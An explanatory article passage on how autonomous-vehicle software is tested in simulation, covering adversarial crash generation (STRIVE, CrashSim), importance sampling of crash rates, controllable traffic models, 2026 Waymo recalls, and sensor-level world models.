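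Testing in staged emergencies can't replace testing in ordinary driving, though. Part I of the Michigan group's *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* cites a finding that over 90% of crashes involving self-driving vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

### Could it happen, and how often does it?

A tester can ask whether the vehicle would avoid a crash in a certain cut-in, or how many crashes such cut-ins will cause per million miles. Answering the first question requires a scene that is possible and gives the vehicle a fair chance to respond. Answering the second also requires knowing how often real drivers cut in like that. The Michigan group runs a separate test for each question.

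Its competency test resembles a driving-licence exam. Two numbers define a cut-in: the distance $d$ to the other car as it starts to move across, and the speed $\Delta v$ at which the tested vehicle is closing on it. The other car then keeps a constant speed and doesn't react, which makes the case easy to repeat on a physical track. The group sorts cases by how hard the tested vehicle has to brake. Ignoring reaction time, that is

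$$a_{\text{needed}}=\frac{\Delta v^2}{2d}$$

A vehicle closing a 10-metre gap at 5 metres a second has to brake at 1.25 metres per second squared to avoid a collision, which passengers would barely notice. At 15 metres a second, it would have to brake at 11.25, more than ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road. The group leaves out unavoidable cases like this one, along with trivially easy ones, and spreads its tests over everything in between.

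A vehicle that passes every case gets a certificate with a confidence level. The calculation assumes that a vehicle that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. In the cut-in example, the group sets the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. If a neural planner braked in time at a gap of 10 metres but failed to at 11 metres, the stated confidence would be too high.

### Searching a traffic model for crashes

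Hand-written scenarios cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. STRIVE, the method in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021), finds others by searching a learned traffic model. The model compresses each road user's future path into a short list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, and a decoder turns the code back into a path. The model also learns a probability $p(z)$ for each code, which is high for common ways of driving and low for unusual ones.

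The search changes the codes instead of moving the cars directly. In simplified form, it looks for

$$\min_z\;\left[\,D(z)-\lambda\log p(z)\,\right]$$

Here $D(z)$ is the distance between the tested vehicle and the closest attacker, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalizes improbable driving. If $\lambda$ were zero, the search would accept any movement the decoder can produce, as long as it ended in a crash.

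Rempe and colleagues first picked out the scenes most likely to yield a useful collision, which left fewer than 500. The search then produced cars that changed lanes into the planner's car, turned or made U-turns in front of it, and pulled into oncoming traffic. The researchers also checked whether the planner could have avoided each crash by taking a different path, because an unavoidable crash is useless for finding faults.

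For comparison, the researchers ran the search without the learned model, using only a simple formula for how a car steers and accelerates. The attackers then drove less realistically, and solutions were harder to find. One measure of realism was the probability of the attacker's code under the learned model, which favours STRIVE because its search already rewards probable codes. More seriously, this measure can give real crashes low scores. A driver who runs into the car ahead while looking at a phone is improbable under any model of ordinary driving, yet such crashes happen every day.

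Testers can also search with a diffusion model, using the guidance described earlier to steer the denoising with a function that rises as one car approaches the tested vehicle. Safe-Sim, a 2024 method by Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues, uses an adversarial objective of this kind. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ECoSim* that such methods need carefully designed objectives and extra computation in every simulation.

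The function's design matters because rewarding only closeness to the tested vehicle would produce a car that drives straight at it. In closed loop, that car could also correct its aim each time the vehicle swerved. Crash counts would then measure how well the software escapes pursuit, which drivers seldom have to do.

### Sampling danger more often and correcting for it

STRIVE and Safe-Sim can show that a crash is possible, but not how often it would happen. For that, the Michigan group uses importance sampling. Its simulator makes dangerous manoeuvres much more common than they are in real traffic, then gives each run a weight that cancels the exaggeration:

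$$\hat P(\text{crash})=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,c_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{P(u_t\mid s_t)}{q(u_t\mid s_t)}$$

$c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. $P(u_t\mid s_t)$ is the real probability of the other drivers' actions $u_t$ at step $t$ in situation $s_t$, and $q(u_t\mid s_t)$ is their probability in the exaggerated simulation.

Suppose each run contains one moment at which a neighbouring car might cut in. Real drivers do so 1 time in 10,000, and the simulator makes them do it 1 time in 10. A run with a cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. If 5 of 1,000 runs end in a crash, all after a cut-in, the estimated crash probability is

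$$\frac{5\times0.001}{1000}=0.000005$$

or 5 in a million. Without the exaggeration, the tester would need about a million runs to see five crashes. Five is still a small number, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 12 in a million.

The result depends on the assumed rate of 1 in 10,000 being accurate. If real drivers cut in 1 time in 1,000, the same five crashes imply 50 in a million, ten times the original estimate. The simulation would not reveal the mistake, because the simulated cut-ins and crashes would look the same. The group therefore depends on its calibration against crash records, which has the weaknesses described in the previous section.

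An unexpected crash in a run without a cut-in raises the estimate far more. Such a run has a weight of about 0.9999/0.9, or 1.11. If one of the five crashes had happened in a run like this, the estimate would be about 1,100 in a million, more than 200 times higher. A vehicle that crashes once in 900 runs without a cut-in is very dangerous, so the higher estimate makes sense. But a tester who stops at 1,000 runs may or may not see such a crash, so the estimate can change greatly from one batch of runs to the next.

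To decide which manoeuvre to make more common, the group multiplies its natural probability by the chance that it leads to a crash:

$$V(u\mid s)=P(u\mid s)\,P(\text{crash}\mid s,u)$$

At each step, the program adds up these values for each nearby vehicle, makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely for the one with the highest total, and leaves the rest driving naturally. The tested software is a black box, so the program estimates the chance of a crash using a model of a human driver instead. If the software has trouble with something that people handle easily, such as a slow cyclist, the estimated danger is close to zero, so that situation comes up only as often as it would in ordinary simulation.

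Importance sampling also needs the probabilities $P$ and $q$ for every movement. Token models compute these directly, but most diffusion models produce samples without probabilities, so a tester can't easily use importance sampling to correct a crash count from guided diffusion.

### When steering makes the danger unrealistic

The learned model makes generated driving look human, and steering it toward dangerous situations moves the output away from what the model learned. Weak steering leaves the scene ordinary, while strong steering may make cars move in physically impossible ways or keep accelerating into a crash that a person would at least have tried to avoid.

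Peng and colleagues measured how people drive just before real crashes, using paths reconstructed from a large American study of everyday driving. They divided each crash into stages by rules about distance, closing speed and braking. The emergency-response stage, when the driver is already braking hard, took up 32% of the process in real crashes. It was almost absent from the crashes generated by STRIVE and by LD-scene, a method that guides a diffusion model with objectives written by a language model. The attacking vehicles in these simulations mostly kept accelerating towards the tested vehicle, while real drivers braked harder and harder as the crash approached.

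The researchers' own generator, CrashSim, borrows the attacker's behaviour from a real crash. A language model that can read images, GPT-4o, looks at a map of the scene and picks a car that could plausibly cause a conflict. The program then searches a small library of real crashes for a similar one and copies its movements, as a distance and a change of heading for each half second, starting from the chosen car's current position. The copied path guides a diffusion model through a function with five parts:

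$$J=w_1J_{\text{path}}+w_2J_{\text{stages}}+w_3J_{\text{collision}}+w_4J_{\text{realism}}+w_5J_{\text{route}}$$

These parts penalize the attacker for departing from the copied movement, reacting earlier or later than the real driver, missing the conflict, leaving the road or hitting somebody else, and taking an implausible route. Only the realism part acts on the other cars, and nothing acts on the tested vehicle.

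The emergency response took up 22% of the process with this guidance and 12% without the library of real crashes, so the library closed half of the gap to the real figure of 32%. CrashSim's drivers still react less than real drivers, which makes the simulated crashes somewhat harder to avoid than they should be.

A set of crashes can also have the wrong mix of types even if each crash is realistic. To measure this, Peng and colleagues sorted crashes into five categories, such as car-following and crossing conflicts, and computed the total variation distance between the real shares $p_k$ and the generated shares $q_k$:

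$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac12\sum_k\left|p_k-q_k\right|$$

CrashSim's distance from the real crash mix was 0.093, so about 9% of its crashes would have to change category to match it. When GPT-4o did not choose the attacker, the distance was 0.281. Most of the remaining error probably comes from the starting scenes. nuScenes contains many cars side by side in adjacent lanes, so the generator produces too many lane-change crashes.

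These comparisons favour CrashSim because its library comes from the same reconstructed crashes that define realistic behaviour in the test, and because GPT-4o's instructions include statistics on real crash types. STRIVE and LD-scene had neither advantage. A stronger test would use crashes from another country or another study. The researchers also generated each conflict around the tested vehicle's recorded path but then let the planners drive differently, so a planner may avoid the danger simply by being elsewhere at the time. They list more reactive traffic as future work.

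Chen and colleagues studied rare manoeuvres that are not necessarily attacks. They took the 0.1% of recorded scenes that were hardest for the token model SMART to predict and picked out eight kinds of behaviour, including tight merges, aggressive U-turns and weaving across several lanes. They then transferred each behaviour to a road user in another scene, chosen at random or because its surroundings were similar. The table compares the results with a separate test on common manoeuvres, such as turning or changing lanes.

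| Steered behaviour | Collision rate | Off-road rate | Driving quality, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (common-manoeuvre test) | 5.6% | 2.5% | 78 |
| Common manoeuvre, similar surroundings | 7.7% | 2.5% | 80 |
| Rare manoeuvre, similar surroundings | 15.7% | 6.6% | 65 |
| Rare manoeuvre, random surroundings | 31.8% | 15.5% | 39 |

Matching the surroundings to the requested manoeuvre halved the collisions, presumably because a tight merge needs a gap of the right size and a U-turn needs room. Rare manoeuvres still led to collisions about twice as often as common ones. Chen and colleagues attribute many of the remaining collisions to the conflict between carrying out the requested manoeuvre and avoiding other road users. Some real drivers misjudge tight merges, so a realistic collision rate is above zero, but nobody knows what it is. When a simulated car carrying out a requested manoeuvre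 hits the tested vehicle, the tester must determine whether the vehicle's software failed or the request forced the crash.

### What control costs in ordinary traffic

Developers would like one model that can produce both ordinary traffic and dangerous scenes on request. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, built a model that lets users adjust how much each road user keeps clear of others, stays on the road, drives slowly and accelerates gently. During training, a program scores each recorded driver on these four measures and gives the scores to the model along with the scene. A user can later set a score by hand, for example to make one car keep less distance from others.

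This model's WOSAC score of 0.7145 was well below those of the leading models without controls. Those models were also trained on their own rollouts, while this one was not, so the gap is a poor estimate of how much the controls lower the score. Even with every control off, 32.5% of road users in the model's validation runs left the road, compared with about 17% in the recordings.

Comparing one model with and without control gives a better estimate. When Ahmadi and colleagues rewarded SMART for passing through chosen points, its realism score fell by only 0.001. ECoSim adds control to a trained model without changing it, by inserting small networks that scale and shift the numbers $h$ passing between its layers:

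$$h'=\gamma(r)\,h+\beta(r)$$

Here $r$ is the request, which can be a sketched path, a behaviour code or a sentence. Training starts with $\gamma$ close to 1 and $\beta$ close to 0, so the model at first behaves as it did before. Adding sketched paths raised the realism score of a small SMART model trained on its own rollouts from 0.7728 to 0.7984, above every uncontrolled model on the leaderboard. But the sketches came from the recorded cars' actual futures, so the model's input already showed roughly where each car would go. The result shows that the model follows instructions well, but not that the traffic remains realistic when the instructions ask for something that never happened.

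A model can also respond strongly to a control without producing the intended behavior. An early version of Lu and colleagues' model had a very high response to the slow-driving control because it stopped the cars. With the control on, 76% of road users were at a standstill, and the average speed was 61% of the recorded speed. The final version kept 95% of the recorded speed. Judged by response alone, the early version would have ranked about six times better, so the researchers also report standstills, speeds and road departures.

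### Floodwater, cones and hand signals

All these methods represent traffic as boxes moving on a map, so they cannot generate a flooded street or a sofa lying in the road. They represent a police officer directing traffic as a pedestrian box, which leaves out the officer's arm signals. An engineer can close a lane by editing the map, but the driving software is then told about the closure directly, while on the road it has to recognize the closure from cones and signs.

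Waymo recalled its vehicles twice in the spring and early summer of 2026 over rare, dangerous conditions. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers 3,791 vehicles. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

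NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles able to drive on freeways without a driver. In six cases in Phoenix in April, the cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to the filing, the software had wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Waymo decided on the recall on 8 June and had updated every affected vehicle by 29 June.

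Neither filing mentions simulation or shows where a simulator failed. Waymo may never have simulated a flooded 40 mph road. It may have simulated one with unrealistic water, or found the fault and judged it too rare to delay a release. The software may also have passed a good simulation and then encountered a combination of conditions that the simulation left out. The recalls exclude faults that simulation caught before they reached the road.

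The descriptions help show which kind of test each failure needed. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), an opinion column on why world models get stuck at roadworks, notes that missing a closure sign is closer to a perception fault, while ranking hazards wrongly is closer to a planning fault. Simulated boxes could test the ranking if someone added a box for the closed area, but only simulated images can test whether the software notices the sign. In the flood case, the software detected the water correctly but judged it badly, although that judgement depended on how deep the water looked.

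### Generating what the sensors would see

Sensor-level world models can show such conditions because they generate camera images, and often laser measurements, as Apollo World does for its simulated rides. Waymo (2026) announced its own model in February, two months before the flood. Waymo started with Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos, most of them unrelated to Waymo's cars, and trained it further to produce laser measurements as well. The general videos should teach the model what a flood or a fire looks like, even if no Waymo car has recorded one.

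Engineers can steer the Waymo model with driving commands, with a layout of roads, lights and road users, or with a written description. The demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant, a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road, and a suburban cul-de-sac under standing water with furniture floating in it. Waymo can also turn a dashcam video into camera and laser data that show the scene as its own car would have recorded it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives a police officer's hand signals as an example of something its software has to interpret from the whole scene. Generated video could in principle show such signals.

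The demonstrations are the announcement's only evidence of accuracy. Viewers can judge whether the water looks realistic, but not whether the laser returns from its surface match those from a real flood, which may affect whether the software detects the water. A video model also doesn't calculate whether a car would float or lose its grip, although loss of control was the danger named in the flood recall.

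*GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the British company Wayve, trained on about 25 million two-second driving clips from the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany. A user can specify the weather, the time of day, the road layout, the tested vehicle's speed and steering, and boxes that set where other road users go. A dangerous cut-in is therefore only as humanlike as the path the user specifies, which could come from a traffic model of the kind discussed above.

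Control and plausibility also conflict in GAIA-2. The model follows requests for ordinary scenes without extra guidance. For rare events and unusual arrangements of cars, Russell and colleagues use a stronger form of guidance, which compares the network's predictions with and without the request and exaggerates the difference. They set its strength between 2 and 20 depending on the scene, and apply it only to the parts of the image that the requested cars occupy, so that it degrades the rest of the scene less. They evaluate the model on whole geographical areas held back from training, which is a good check that it hasn't memorized streets, but we learn little from this about how it handles floods unless the held-back areas contain some.

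*HelloWorld* (2026), which gives the most detailed measurements of the three, generates video for seven cameras at once, with laser data based on the images. On nuScenes, it has a Fréchet inception distance of 7.75, a measure of how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, where zero means no difference. The equivalent figure for video clips is 41.08, about half that of the nearest comparable model. Both figures describe ordinary driving, which is what nuScenes contains.

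Other tests bear more directly on whether driving software would be fooled:

| Check | HelloWorld | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between overlapping cameras | 4.18 pixels | 1.73 pixels |
| Error in following a commanded path, 29 frames | 0.68 m | not applicable |
| Error in following a commanded path, 100 frames | 5.59 m | not applicable |

If overlapping cameras show an object in different places, software that combines their images may misplace it or miss it. The path error matters even more in a closed loop. If the driving software brakes to stop 3 metres before a row of cones, the generated images may show the car already among them. Some of the 5.59 metres may come from the separate program that estimates the path from the video, but the error clearly grows with time. *HelloWorld* distinguishes generating interactive video from a validated driving simulation, which would also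 need reactive traffic, a model of how the car moves, and tests with driving software in the loop.

Wayve reports that simulated tests with GAIA-3, the successor to GAIA-2, closely match real driving results, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International. To judge the claim, outsiders would need to know how many drives Wayve compared and whether the software failed in the same places in simulation and in real driving.

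Waymo could use the recalls to run this comparison on rare conditions. It presumably has the sensor recordings from the flooded road in April and from the cones in May. It could start its world model a few seconds before each event and let the model generate the rest, with the simulated car running the software version that was on the real car that day. If the simulated car also slowed for the water without stopping in most of many repeated runs, the simulation would have reproduced a real failure. Waymo would have to keep these events out of the model's training data, because the model might otherwise reproduce the recordings.
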